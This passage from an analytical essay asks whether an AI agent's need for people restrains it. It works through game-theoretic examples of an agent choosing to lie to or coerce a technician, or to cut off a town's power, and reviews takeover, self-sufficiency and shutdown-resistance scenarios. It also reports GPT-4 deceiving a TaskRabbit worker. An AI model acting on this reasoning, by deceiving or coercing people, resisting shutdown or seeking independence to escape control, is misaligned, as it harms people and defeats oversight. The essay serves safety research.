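which means that *q* must be at least two-thirds. If *q* were 0.75, an agent would expect three further evenings and would hold back. If *q* were 0.25, it would expect only a third of an evening and would cheat.

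Uncertainty has a similar effect on an agent that has the building to itself. Suppose its job has no fixed end, but after each day there is a 2 per cent chance that the company cancels it. The expected loss from an immediate blackout is then about 332, as it was for the agent that gave each day 2 per cent less weight than the last. This agent never knows that its job is about to end, so it refrains from a step worth 300 until the day of the cancellation. If the chance of cancellation were 5 per cent a day, the expected loss would be about 257, and the agent would take the step on the first day.

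Users of a shared resource can cooperate perfectly and still destroy it once they no longer need it. In the shared-resource game that Willis and colleagues used, the players together earn the most if they all hold back until the final round and then take everything. This permanently destroys the stock, which doesn't reduce their earnings because the game is over, but anyone who still needed the resource would lose it.

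### Whether language models notice the end

Some language models behave much as the theory of known endings predicts. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on games including the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting (refusing to cooperate) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In games that the models knew would last ten rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round, more than 54 per cent through the ninth, and never in the tenth.

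Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour in the first nine rounds was a poor guide to its behaviour in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 also became less cooperative, but it still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, though it may not have reasoned backwards from the end. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in any round.

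Other models respond to whether a game has a fixed end, but not to how close that end is. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft, Teo (2026) found that Qwen 2.5 models contributed more to a common fund when the game had no fixed end. But in games with a fixed end, they did not cut their contributions in the last round, even when the instructions pointed it out. These are older and mostly small models, so newer ones may well contribute less in the last round.

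In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), players saw the current round number but not the total. Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through the fifteenth and last round. That fits the idea that hiding the end removes the last-round problem, but the evidence is weak without a comparison to the same models in a game with a known end.

An agent acts on its own estimate of how much longer it will need the resource, and that estimate may be wrong. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a Gemini model in a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. The model argued for cooperating because it expected the game to last four rounds on average, but the correct figure is one and a third. Against a partner who cooperated until someone cheated, cooperating would have earned it 4 points on average and cheating about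 5.3. This error made the model more cooperative, but an agent that wrongly thought its job was nearly over would be less careful than its real need warranted.

### A reward for being able to do later tasks

Designers could also give the agent a need that outlasts its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room can't later put flowers in it. Their method adds an extra reward to the reward for the current task:

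R(s) = β × D(s) × [F(1) × V₁(s) + F(2) × V₂(s) + …]

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| s | The current state of the world |
| F(i) | The chance that the later task will be task *i* |
| Vᵢ(s) | How well the agent could do task *i* starting from *s* |
| γ | A number below 1, also read as the chance that the current task goes on for another step |
| D(s) | 1 if the current task has just ended, otherwise 1 − γ |
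| β | The weight of later tasks relative to the current one |

In this method, each later task is to reach a particular state of the world, and every possible state is equally likely to be the goal. If the agent could reach that state in *N* steps, Vᵢ is γᴺ (or the average of γᴺ, if chance affects the route). If the agent can no longer reach it, Vᵢ is zero.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and there are two possible later tasks, one 2 steps away and the other 5. Their values are 0.81 and 0.59, which average 0.70. If the agent's action puts the second task five steps further away, the average falls to 0.58. If it makes the second task impossible, the average falls to about 0.41. So the agent loses more reward for greater damage. This isn't true of simpler methods that only reward the agent for being able to return to the starting state. Once the task requires anything irreversible, such as breaking eggs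 for an omelette, the agent has already lost that reward and loses no further reward if it also sets fire to the kitchen.

### Stopping the agent from guarding everything

The extra reward gives the agent a reason to obstruct other people. If someone is about to eat a plate of food, the agent can keep every later task that involves the food possible by taking it away. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

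They show how easily it arises in a world with two states. The world starts in the first state, and if the agent does what it would do by default, it moves to the second and can never return. If the agent blocks the change, it can still reach either state later. Ignoring the current task, the agent does better to block the change whenever

F(1) > (1 − γ) × F(2)

With γ at 0.99, the agent would block the change unless a later task in the second state were at least 100 times as likely as one in the first. An agent with this reward in the data centre might stop the grid operator from retiring an old substation in case a later task needed it.

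Krakovna and colleagues correct this with a baseline policy, a default course of action such as doing nothing. At each step, the method computes the state the world would be in if the agent had followed the baseline from the start. A hypothetical second agent then starts from that state and pursues the same goal. The real agent gets credit for a later task only once both agents would have reached the goal, so the value of task *i* becomes γ raised to the larger of the numbers of steps the two agents need.

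If the diner would have eaten the food anyway, the imagined agent can't do the tasks that involve it. Those tasks then earn the real agent no extra reward, whatever it does, so it has no reason to take the plate. The vase would have stayed intact by default, so breaking it still reduces the agent's extra reward. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance events, no other behaviour earns more of the extra reward than following the baseline.

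Chance events make the comparison harder. If a visitor knocks over the vase one time in ten, the agent should leave it alone on that occasion and still avoid breaking it on the other nine. The baseline would have to include the same visitor making the same movements, and it is unclear how to arrange that outside a simulation.

Where the baseline starts also matters. If an agent opens a door to go shopping, the wind may later blow in and break a vase. A baseline that starts at the beginning of the task, when the door is shut, gives the agent a reason to close the door behind it. If the baseline restarts at every step, the open door counts as normal. But starting at the beginning can make an agent undo its own work. If its task is to rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, it may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

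### Results in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. In one, a plate of sushi moves along a belt towards a diner, and the agent can interfere by taking the plate off the belt. In the others, the shortest route to the goal breaks a vase or pushes boxes into places where nobody can move them again. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per run after training.

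| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For later tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| For later tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not run |
| For later tasks, with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

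Only the future-task reward with a baseline avoided both interference and side effects. The exact calculation ran out of memory with three boxes, so the team also trained a small neural network to estimate how reachable each goal was. That version prevented about two-thirds of the side effects in the largest world.

In the data centre, such a reward would preserve part of the agent's expected loss as the job ended. To deter a step worth 300 on the last day, the agent would have to lose more than about 75 from later tasks for each day of a 20-day blackout. The designers would have to set β high enough to produce that loss, but low enough that the agent still did its job. Krakovna and colleagues used the highest value that still let their agent finish its task.

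Because the method counts every possible state as a goal, it can protect things the agent will never need. But it measures only what the agent itself could do later. An agent that took the factory key might keep most of its own options while locking everyone else out, so Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues replaced the agent's future tasks with those of other agents, which may have different abilities. They warn that their version can give an agent a reason never to finish, since it is penalized for the state it leaves behind only when it finishes. They prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, one of which is that every extra step carries a penalty.

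### Later work on the idea

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a broader justification for the method. It considers an agent that starts with a rough objective and later learns the true one. The agent does best by balancing the rough objective against its ability to pursue a range of others, and the future-task reward is approximately a special case of this balance. The later the agent expects to learn the true objective, the less reason it has to preserve that ability.

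Their experiments used a related method that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue randomly chosen goals. They trained an agent this way in two gridworlds and compared it with an ordinary one on 1,000 random objectives. The objectives were new to both agents and took effect after ten steps. The penalised agent scored higher on 78 per cent of them in a world with a box but on only 49 per cent in a world with a pedestrian to avoid, and the team could not explain the difference.

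No published work appears to have tested the future-task reward on language-model agents. The method needs a set of possible goal states and an estimate of how far away each one is, which is manageable for boxes on a grid but much harder for an agent with a web browser and a bank account. Turner and colleagues also point out that someone can describe the motive they want an AI to have without knowing how to train the AI to have it.

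## Estimating when the agent will have substitutes

So far the agent in the data centre has had no substitute to use in a blackout, so *s* in the decision rule, the share of the work that a substitute could do, has been zero. With 50 days of work left, the agent expects to lose 400 × (1 − *s*) by overloading the substation and gains 300, so it goes ahead once *s* is more than a quarter.

| Substitute | Share of work that continues | Expected loss | What the agent does |
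| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 400 | Holds back |
| Generators with fuel for 2 of the 20 days | 10% | 360 | Holds back |
| Generators with fuel for 6 days | 30% | 280 | Goes ahead |
| A second cloud region with room for 40% of the work | 40% | 240 | Goes ahead |
| Six days' fuel and the second region | 58% | 168 | Goes ahead |

A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area where customers can rent machines. The town has no share in the fuel or the second region, so its expected loss is 4,000 whenever the agent goes ahead.

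An agent can also replace a server with cached data, meaning its own stored copy. An agent that has already copied a public archive loses little if its requests knock the archive offline, although other readers lose access. Some copies go out of date quickly, such as a list of prices, which may be useless within a day, while a rainfall record may be useful for years.

Substitutes can fail at the same time as the thing they replace. A second region on the same grid would lose power in the same blackout, leaving *s* at zero. An assessor should trace the dependency chain of each substitute before counting it.

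A substitute that the agent expects but does not yet have may also remove the restraint. If the agent expects a second region with room for all its work to open on day 8 of the blackout, it would lose only eight days, for an expected loss of 160. Any full substitute due within 15 days removes the restraint. If the agent gave the region only a 50 per cent chance of opening on day 8 and no chance of opening later, its expected loss would be 280, and it would still go ahead.

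### Why dependence is a reason to become independent

Omohundro's reasoning implies that an agent that depends on the grid should look for a way to do without it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a 20-day blackout that has nothing to do with the agent. A full backup supply would save the agent an expected loss of 20. It would also let the agent gain 300 by running every machine through the evening peak without risking its own work. The backup is therefore worth 320 to the agent, nearly all of it because the agent no longer has to be careful with the grid.

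The company might buy the same backup because blackouts are expensive. The agent would then lose its reason to spare the substation without having done anything to end its dependence on it, and the town's expected loss from the agent would rise from zero to 4,000.

The company could avoid this by shutting off the backup after any blackout the agent caused. The agent would then be protected against accidents but would still lose 20 days' work if it overloaded the substation. This would work only if the company could tell who caused a blackout and the agent believed the company would shut off the backup.

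### Whether an AI could afford to kill everyone

The largest substitution would be replacing people. In an AI Impacts post, Jeffrey Heninger argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. He thinks a very capable AI might be able to learn all the necessary work, but it could not be confident of this without trying. Even robots with hands as good as ours would not be enough, because most people have such hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

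An AI that killed everyone before testing whether it could make chips and maintain its own power grid would be risking its future. It could test these skills beforehand, but Heninger thinks people would detect this much more easily than they would detect an AI lying about its goals. The AI could also persuade or coerce the people who already have the skills. He thinks this would be harder than winning over a few people of its choosing, because the AI would need all the skilled people and they are spread around the world.

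Heninger's argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. An AI without them would not be deterred by the prospect of dooming itself, though he points out that it would also have less reason to seize resources.

The AI could act first and build its replacement industry afterwards if it was confident enough of succeeding, as the forum contributors said of chip factories. It would have to weigh the risk of failing to build that industry in time against the risk that people might switch it off or release a rival AI while it waited. Suppose an AI that acted now would have a 30 per cent chance of failing to rebuild, and that testing everything first would remove this risk. It would do better to test if the chance of someone stopping it during the tests were 10 per cent, but to act now if that chance were 40 per cent.

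Heninger's two points therefore work against each other. The more easily people can notice the tests, the more dangerous testing is for the AI, and the better the gamble looks by comparison. The AI could also keep working with people, which may be its safest option as long as they don't plan to replace it.

The AI could avoid this gamble by automating people's work gradually, a route Richard Ngo raised in reply to Neyer. Ngo expects automation to happen by default, since people will not always be the cheapest workers. Automation would also reduce people's power over decisions about the future, which would suit an AI whose goals conflicted with theirs. If automation happens this way, employers will routinely test the replacements, so nobody will find the tests suspicious.

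Neyer doubted that an AI would bother to replace human workers with robots. A human worker uses about 90 watts, heals without outside repair, and can both unplug a fibre optic cable and debug a neural network. At Google he had found that getting a robot to reliably reseat optical cables was "really, really hard". Donald Hobson answered that robots could take ten times as long as people and still be good enough, if they were reliable. A welding robot can also start work as soon as it receives instructions, whereas a person needs long training.

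Neyer is probably right that people are cheaper than robots for many jobs today. But an AI comparing them would also consider that people can switch it off, so it might accept robots that cost more and work more slowly.

### Dependence as a limit on what an AI can do

An AI that needs people may be unable to wipe them out even if it wants to. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer describes a 2025 study that he led at RAND, an American research organisation. His team of three asked whether an AI could cause human extinction, without asking whether it would try. They concluded that it would fail unless it had four things:

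1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that would do the killing;
3. the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to carry on without people to support it.

The last of these matters because some people would survive the first attack, and the AI would need to keep running to reach them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports the study's finding that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

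This limit does not require the AI to foresee the shutdown or care about it, so it holds even for an AI willing to destroy itself. But it takes effect only after a catastrophe has begun, so it may save the last survivors but not the people who die before the power fails.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control without killing everyone. It pointed out that the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI might also hire the people it needed with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. Once in control, it could take as long as it liked to replace them. On this view, the need for human maintainers would only postpone extinction.

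In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin imagines how an AI might build its own infrastructure without any miraculous technology. It would take power in one country through human puppets and build a robot industry there before attacking everyone else. Robots would have to build more robots until the industry was comparable in size to the world economy. He considers chip factories the main difficulty and guesses, without giving a calculation, that the buildup might take about a year.

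Turchin expects the AI to be most vulnerable during this period, because other countries could see the industry growing and attack it. In his scenario the AI would build underground where it could, but he admits that hiding something this large could be difficult.

### What counts as a self-sufficient AI

Arguments about whether AI could survive without people often don't specify what survival would involve. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, a research group that tests AI systems, defined self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with its physical infrastructure, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

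Such a population would have to repair and eventually replace its power supply and buildings. At first it could add copies by making its software more efficient, but further growth would require it to mine quartz, make chips and build power plants. Over a longer period it would also need new sources of materials as old ones ran out, and protection from dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can disrupt power grids.

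Ability alone would not meet the definition. An AI might be able to run every machine in a power plant, but if people still did the maintenance by hand, it might have no robots to take over when those people died. Cotra thinks companies would deploy such robots quickly because automation would make their work faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years.

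An AI can lose its reason to spare people well before it is fully self-sufficient. If it has five years of work left, it needs equipment that will last five years, and it may have no use for more copies of itself. Forecasts of full self-sufficiency therefore give too late a date for when an AI with a bounded task could lose that reason.

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that a sector of the economy would cross on the way to doing without people:

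- **Adequacy.** Machines can produce something without people, however slowly. Farming has not reached this point, because even the best tractors and harvesters would produce nothing if nobody could work on a farm.
- **Parity.** Removing the AI systems would slow the sector down more than removing all the people would.
- **Supremacy.** Removing the people would increase output. Chess is already like this, since a computer playing alone wins more games for the money than a computer with a human partner.

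These thresholds apply to AI production, meaning everything used to make and run AI systems, from chip factories to power plants. If all people disappeared, *s* would be zero before adequacy, slightly above zero once AI production reached it, and more than one after supremacy. An AI with little to gain by acting against people would have reason to wait until *s* was close to one, but an AI that expected its developers to shut it down next month might act when its machines could barely sustain AI production without people.

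### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She debates this with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 interview in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at under 10 per cent, and the chance of it never happening at 10 or 20 per cent.

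The two disagree about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is their "brains", as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, so better AI might make these useful. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. The human hand has many touch sensors and can pick things up without crushing them. A human body can work for decades, whereas a robot prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs within days.

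Lee also thinks machines spread slowly even when they work. Six years before the interview, he saw Starship delivery robots carrying lunches around a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He expects that once a robot can do everything a person can, building 100 million or a billion affordable ones will take another 10 to 20 years.

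Cotra asks whether he would extrapolate if the number of adequate robots were doubling every year. If factories made 10,000 in the first year and doubled production each year, and none wore out, there would be about 10 million robots after ten years and over 160 million after 14. Ten years would be about enough if an AI population needed 10 million robots, but not if it needed 100 million.

Lee answers that robots also have to last. If each one worked for only a week, factories would need to make over five billion a year to keep 100 million running. If production kept doubling at the same rate, this would delay a fleet of that size by only about six years, from the fourteenth year to the twentieth. But Lee doubts that anyone would pay for robots that broke down every week, so the doubling might never start.

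Their other disagreement concerns tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know how to handle particular machines and their faults.

Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on much of this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. She also expects AI to get better at learning from textbooks and experiments, so that it could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and then improve. Lee is less sure that automating the work would be profitable. He suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and still need people to step in when a machine goes wrong.

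Lee has the stronger case about robots and factories because he can point to machines that worked but still spread slowly. His experience is less useful for judging how quickly a much more capable AI could solve the problems that slowed them, and Cotra's forecast relies on large gains in AI ability. She also thinks AI could bypass humanoid robots by designing small self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee thinks this might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

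### Cooperation on the way to independence

An AI that wants to stop needing people may do best to work with them until it no longer does. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) suggests that it could build its own industry away from Earth. Machines can tolerate places that people cannot, and Mars has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and a wide range of metals. The AI would at first import precision parts from Earth and build mostly with local materials, then gradually learn to make the parts itself. Potapov thinks this might take decades or a century.

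Until then, a fight with humanity could cut off the imports the project depended on. Potapov argues that the AI would therefore have good reason to cooperate early, and less reason to fight later because people would have less power to switch it off. He bases this on a model by Saklakov in which an AI can either accept some chance of shutdown at every step or confront humanity, which removes that chance but brings a one-time loss.

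A small calculation shows how the two effects interact. Suppose a year of operation is worth 1 to the AI, and it gives each year 5 per cent less weight than the one before. If nobody ever shut it down, its future would be worth 20. The table compares an early stage, when it still needs Earth, with a late stage, when it mostly does not. The figures for shutdown risk and the losses from a fight are invented.

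| | Early | Late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of shutdown | 5% | 1% |
| Value of the future if it cooperates | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Gain from removing the shutdown risk | 9.7 | 3.2 |
| Cost of a fight | 15 | 2 |
| Best choice | Cooperate | Fight |

Independence reduces the AI's gain from a fight by two-thirds, as Potapov expects. But it also reduces the AI's losses, because fighting no longer deprives it of supplies from Earth. If its losses after independence were 5 instead of 2, the AI would go on cooperating. The outcome depends on whether the gain or the losses fall faster, and Potapov estimates neither.

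Potapov asks why an independent AI would not turn on people. He answers that it would have less to fight over, since it would not need Earth's resources and people could no longer control it. He does not claim that independence would make the AI benevolent. His point about resources is weak, because an AI that can use the materials on Mars may still have a use for those on Earth, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem shows.

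AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, tells a faster story set on Earth. In one of its two endings, an AI called Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in late 2027, but people might still be able to "pull the plug". Agent-5 instead works within the existing political system and makes itself useful.

The United States and China, racing to build weapons, then open special economic zones where AI plans the factories. Displaced workers come for the high pay, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new factories' output goes into building more factories. By the end of 2028, the factories are making a million robots a month. At Cotra's hypothetical rate of doubling every year, going from 10,000 robots a year to that output would take a little over ten years.

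The forecasters justify this speed by imagining superintelligent planners who convert existing factories, as governments converted car plants during the Second World War. They also note that a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. They estimate that a fully independent robot economy would double in about a year, and that trade with people would make it grow faster. Cooperation would therefore shorten the time until the AI no longer needs people.

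By 2029 only a few industries still have anything to sell to the robot economy. A successor AI waits longer than it has to, because waiting makes success more certain and each peaceful week makes people trust it more. It kills them in mid-2030, when they are in the way of its expansion.

This story shows how an AI could acquire substitutes openly, because governments and investors would pay for them, but it is not evidence that such events are likely.

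### Signs that the dependence is ending

For an ordinary agent, an assessor can look for new accounts in other cloud regions, copies of data that the task does not require, and contracts for backup power. The agent may have arranged these simply as careful engineering. The assessor can recalculate *s* without knowing the motive, because a backup weakens the restraint either way.

For an AI population, Neyer suggested watching for a sealed data centre where machines repair everything and the only outside supplies are discarded consumer electronics. He called this a "HUGE canary in the coalmine", but said in 2022 that the industry was far from it. Such a site would need no technicians or chip factory. However, it would be a late sign, because its owners would have to solve many smaller problems first.

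Cotra and Lee named earlier things to watch over the next two or three years.

| What to watch | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| Robotic hands | Rapid improvement would support Cotra's forecast |
| General-purpose robot control | No progress would make Cotra expect a longer wait |
| Number, cost and ease of repair of humanoid robots | A rapid increase in cheap, reliable ones would make Lee expect self-sufficiency sooner |
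| Tasks that machines do in chip factories and power production | Cotra expects a steady rise if her forecast is right |

Lee and Cotra disagree about how to read the last row. Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 per cent of the work in many jobs while a person does the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or repairing it. If that happened without a boom in humanoid robots, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would count any automation of these tasks as progress towards self-sufficiency.

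Lee's point implies that the share of steps automated can be a poor estimate of *s*. A factory that has automated 99 per cent of its steps may still produce nothing if nobody can do the remaining 1 per cent. An assessor who set *s* = 0.99 for that factory would think the AI almost independent when it might have to stop within a day. The same factory could become independent very quickly once a robot could do the last step.

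People may not notice when machines become able to replace human workers. Cotra points out that people would have no reason to hand a whole sector over to machines that could barely run it, so machines could reach that point without anyone testing for it. She expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still help here and there, and it is unclear whether the AI could do without them.

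She would therefore like someone to map the whole AI production chain, count the people it needs, and track that number over time. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people.

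## Judging what the need for human cooperation protects

If today's AI population needs tens of millions of people, as Cotra guesses, that is about 1 per cent of humanity or less. That need gives an AI no reason to protect anyone else, except where harm to others would spread to the people it needs. How well the need protects those people depends on what the AI wants from them and whether they have to be willing.

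The agent in the data centre relies on people in very different ways:

| Person | What the agent needs from them | Whether they must be willing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technician | Skilled repairs | Largely, since she could do bad work without anyone noticing |
| Grid control-room staff | A steady supply | Not towards the agent, because they run the grid for everyone |
| Manager at the company | Permission to keep running | Yes, though the manager may have false information |
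| Official who approves a new power line | One signature | Only on the day of signing |
| Resident of the town | Nothing | No |

### Four ways to get someone's help

Suppose a server's processor fails on a Sunday night and the agent wants the technician to come in. It could offer her double pay or truthfully explain why the job is urgent. It could also lie that the server holds a hospital's records, or threaten to publish her private messages. Any of these might get the server repaired, but they would affect her differently.

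| Method | Can she refuse? | Does she know the facts? | What she has afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paying | Yes | Usually | Money that she preferred to a free evening |
| Persuading honestly | Yes | Yes | A result she thought worth the trouble |
| Deceiving | Yes, but she decides on false grounds | No | Perhaps nothing she wanted |
| Coercing | Only by accepting the threatened harm | Often | Nothing, and the agent can repeat the threat |

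Paying the technician or persuading her honestly respects her choice but doesn't protect anyone else. She might accept double pay to install a switch that lets the agent cut off the town.

An indifferent agent would choose whichever method served its job best. Suppose each repair is worth 50 to it and an honest deal costs it 10. Lying would save the 10, but there is a 15 per cent chance that the technician finds out and never helps again. If the agent will need her only once more after tonight, the expected loss from lying is at most 0.15 × 50 = 7.5, so it lies. If it will need her twice more, two honest deals would net it 80, so the expected loss is at least 0.15 × 80 = 12 and it deals honestly. But if a hundred other technicians could do the work, losing one would hardly matter, and the agent might lie every time.

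*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) recalls a test in which GPT-4 had to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. When the worker asked why it needed help, GPT-4 pretended to be blind. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, so needing someone's cooperation led the agent to deceive rather than to take care.

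An agent can also combine these methods. In his reply to Neyer, Hobson imagined an AI that earns money by selling computer games, poses as a chief executive who works remotely, and sets up a small robot company. Its employees would receive real wages without knowing whom they worked for or what the robots were for. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) similarly expect that a rogue AI that still needed human labour could pay people to complete tasks, secretly influence leaders and public opinion, or hack critical infrastructure.

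### The case that trade keeps people safe

Some writers think a capable AI would treat people well because it would gain so much from their cooperation. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe two early versions of this view. Waser (2008) argued that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade, like resources, help with almost any goal. Hall (2007) expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically in order to gain from trade.

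Others compare people to bees. Humans could probably wipe out bees, which sometimes sting them, but they look after bees because crops need pollinating. An AI might likewise look after people because they are useful or might become useful. It could also lose less by cooperating than by fighting, since even a much weaker opponent can do a lot of damage when desperate.

The comparison also shows that this protection can be narrow. A fruit grower who rents hives each spring has a reason to keep those bees alive, but not the wild bees across the valley if the hives are enough. Being useful also does not guarantee good treatment. People need chickens for meat and eggs, so they keep billions of them, many in very bad conditions.

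Another argument is that AI systems need people for physical work they cannot yet do themselves. People supply computers and electricity to the AI systems they find most useful, so an AI that wants more of both may do best by working for people. If several AI systems depended on people, some might also defend people against the others. The usual reply is that a hostile AI would cooperate too, while regularly checking whether it could manage without help.

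Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite.

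This is reasonable evidence that trade can give people a stake in peace. Some of the correlation may arise because people prefer to trade with peaceful neighbours, though this cannot explain the Israeli result. But none of these cases involves a trading partner that could become far stronger than everyone else and replace the people it traded with.

### When force becomes cheaper than trade

The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model trades only while trade brings it more than force would, so it may stop trading if force comes to require fewer resources, even if both sides were gaining from the trade.

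Suppose the agent pays the town's residents to switch off their heaters in the evening and uses the electricity they save. After paying them, it is 200 better off. If it hacked the grid's switches and took the same electricity, it would gain 300, but the operator might catch it and impose a loss of 400. With a 40 per cent chance of getting caught, hacking is worth 300 − 160 = 140, so the agent pays. If the chance falls to 20 per cent, hacking is worth 220, so the agent stops paying and cuts the residents off, even though they are as useful to it as before.

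Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about humanity as a whole. They accept that people and a self-preserving AI might strike a deal that benefits both, but expect it to last only until the AI can take over. Likewise, two countries with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each can destroy the other, but that deterrent would disappear if one found a way to win with near certainty.

Bengio and colleagues also compare AI with animals. A predator cannot hunt its prey to extinction without starving, but an invasive species competes with native species for the same niche and may do better without them. They think the invasive species may be the better comparison, because developers design AI systems to do things people do. An AI might also break a deal before it was sure of winning if it knew a newer version was about to replace it.

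An AI could use force on the people it needs without killing them. When Neyer hoped that an AI would be gentle with its workers, Ngo replied that rulers have often enslaved people. Neyer agreed that this was a risk, but thought enslavement would require a single world government, because free countries would otherwise constantly attack the AI's hardware. That seems too hopeful, because slave-owning societies have survived for centuries alongside free ones, often trading with them.

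The difficulty of supervising skilled work is a better reason to expect some gentleness. An overseer can weigh a cotton harvest, but may not be able to tell whether an engineer has tried her hardest to fix a machine. Hobson also pointed out that people who are treated badly cause trouble. An AI may therefore have to keep its chip engineers fairly content while it forces other people to dig ditches. Better surveillance would weaken even the engineers' protection.

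Coercion can continue even when it ruins the trade a country needs. Salib and Goldstein quote a history of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took all the assets of the merchants it convicted and used those assets to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones, because they lost their loans if the borrower went to prison. This badly hurt Portugal, but the Inquisition kept the money while others bore most of the loss.

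### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose changing the law to make peace more profitable. They would give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can. Their proposal is for systems whose goals differ from people's and which are strong enough to be dangerous in a conflict but not to be sure of winning.

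Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete it. If the AI's goals overlapped with the company's by 40 per cent, the company would want to replace it with an AI whose goals overlapped by 80 per cent. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to resist. Threatening to punish it would not deter it much, because it already expects to be deleted.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. People could attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it. The AI could attack by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their goals.

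| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are invented, but their order matters. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both would get 3,000 if they left each other alone.

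Giving the AI only a right not to be deleted might not solve this. Suppose the right limited what people could take from an obedient AI, so that the AI got 1,500 and people got 3,500. The AI would then do better by obeying than by attacking, and people would still prefer this to leaving it alone. But if attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right could work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile, so people would get less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. The AI might also expect people to withdraw the right later, because they would get more without it.

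Trade can make both sides better off. An AI might design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time to use as it liked. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. Without contracts, a party that took the other's goods and gave nothing in return would get 5, so nobody would risk trading. If a court made the cheat pay compensation and legal costs, cheating would yield only 2.

A gain of 3 is tiny compared with 5,000, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, whereas an attack ends the trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001. The plan relies on many small contracts because a single promise not to destroy the other side would be unenforceable, since the courts might not survive a breach.

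### Objections to the trading game

Peace in this model depends on future trade. If an attacker could keep what it had already earned, it would do better to attack once fewer than 1,667 exchanges remained. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result requires trade with no fixed end. They leave out discounting, which they say would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed.

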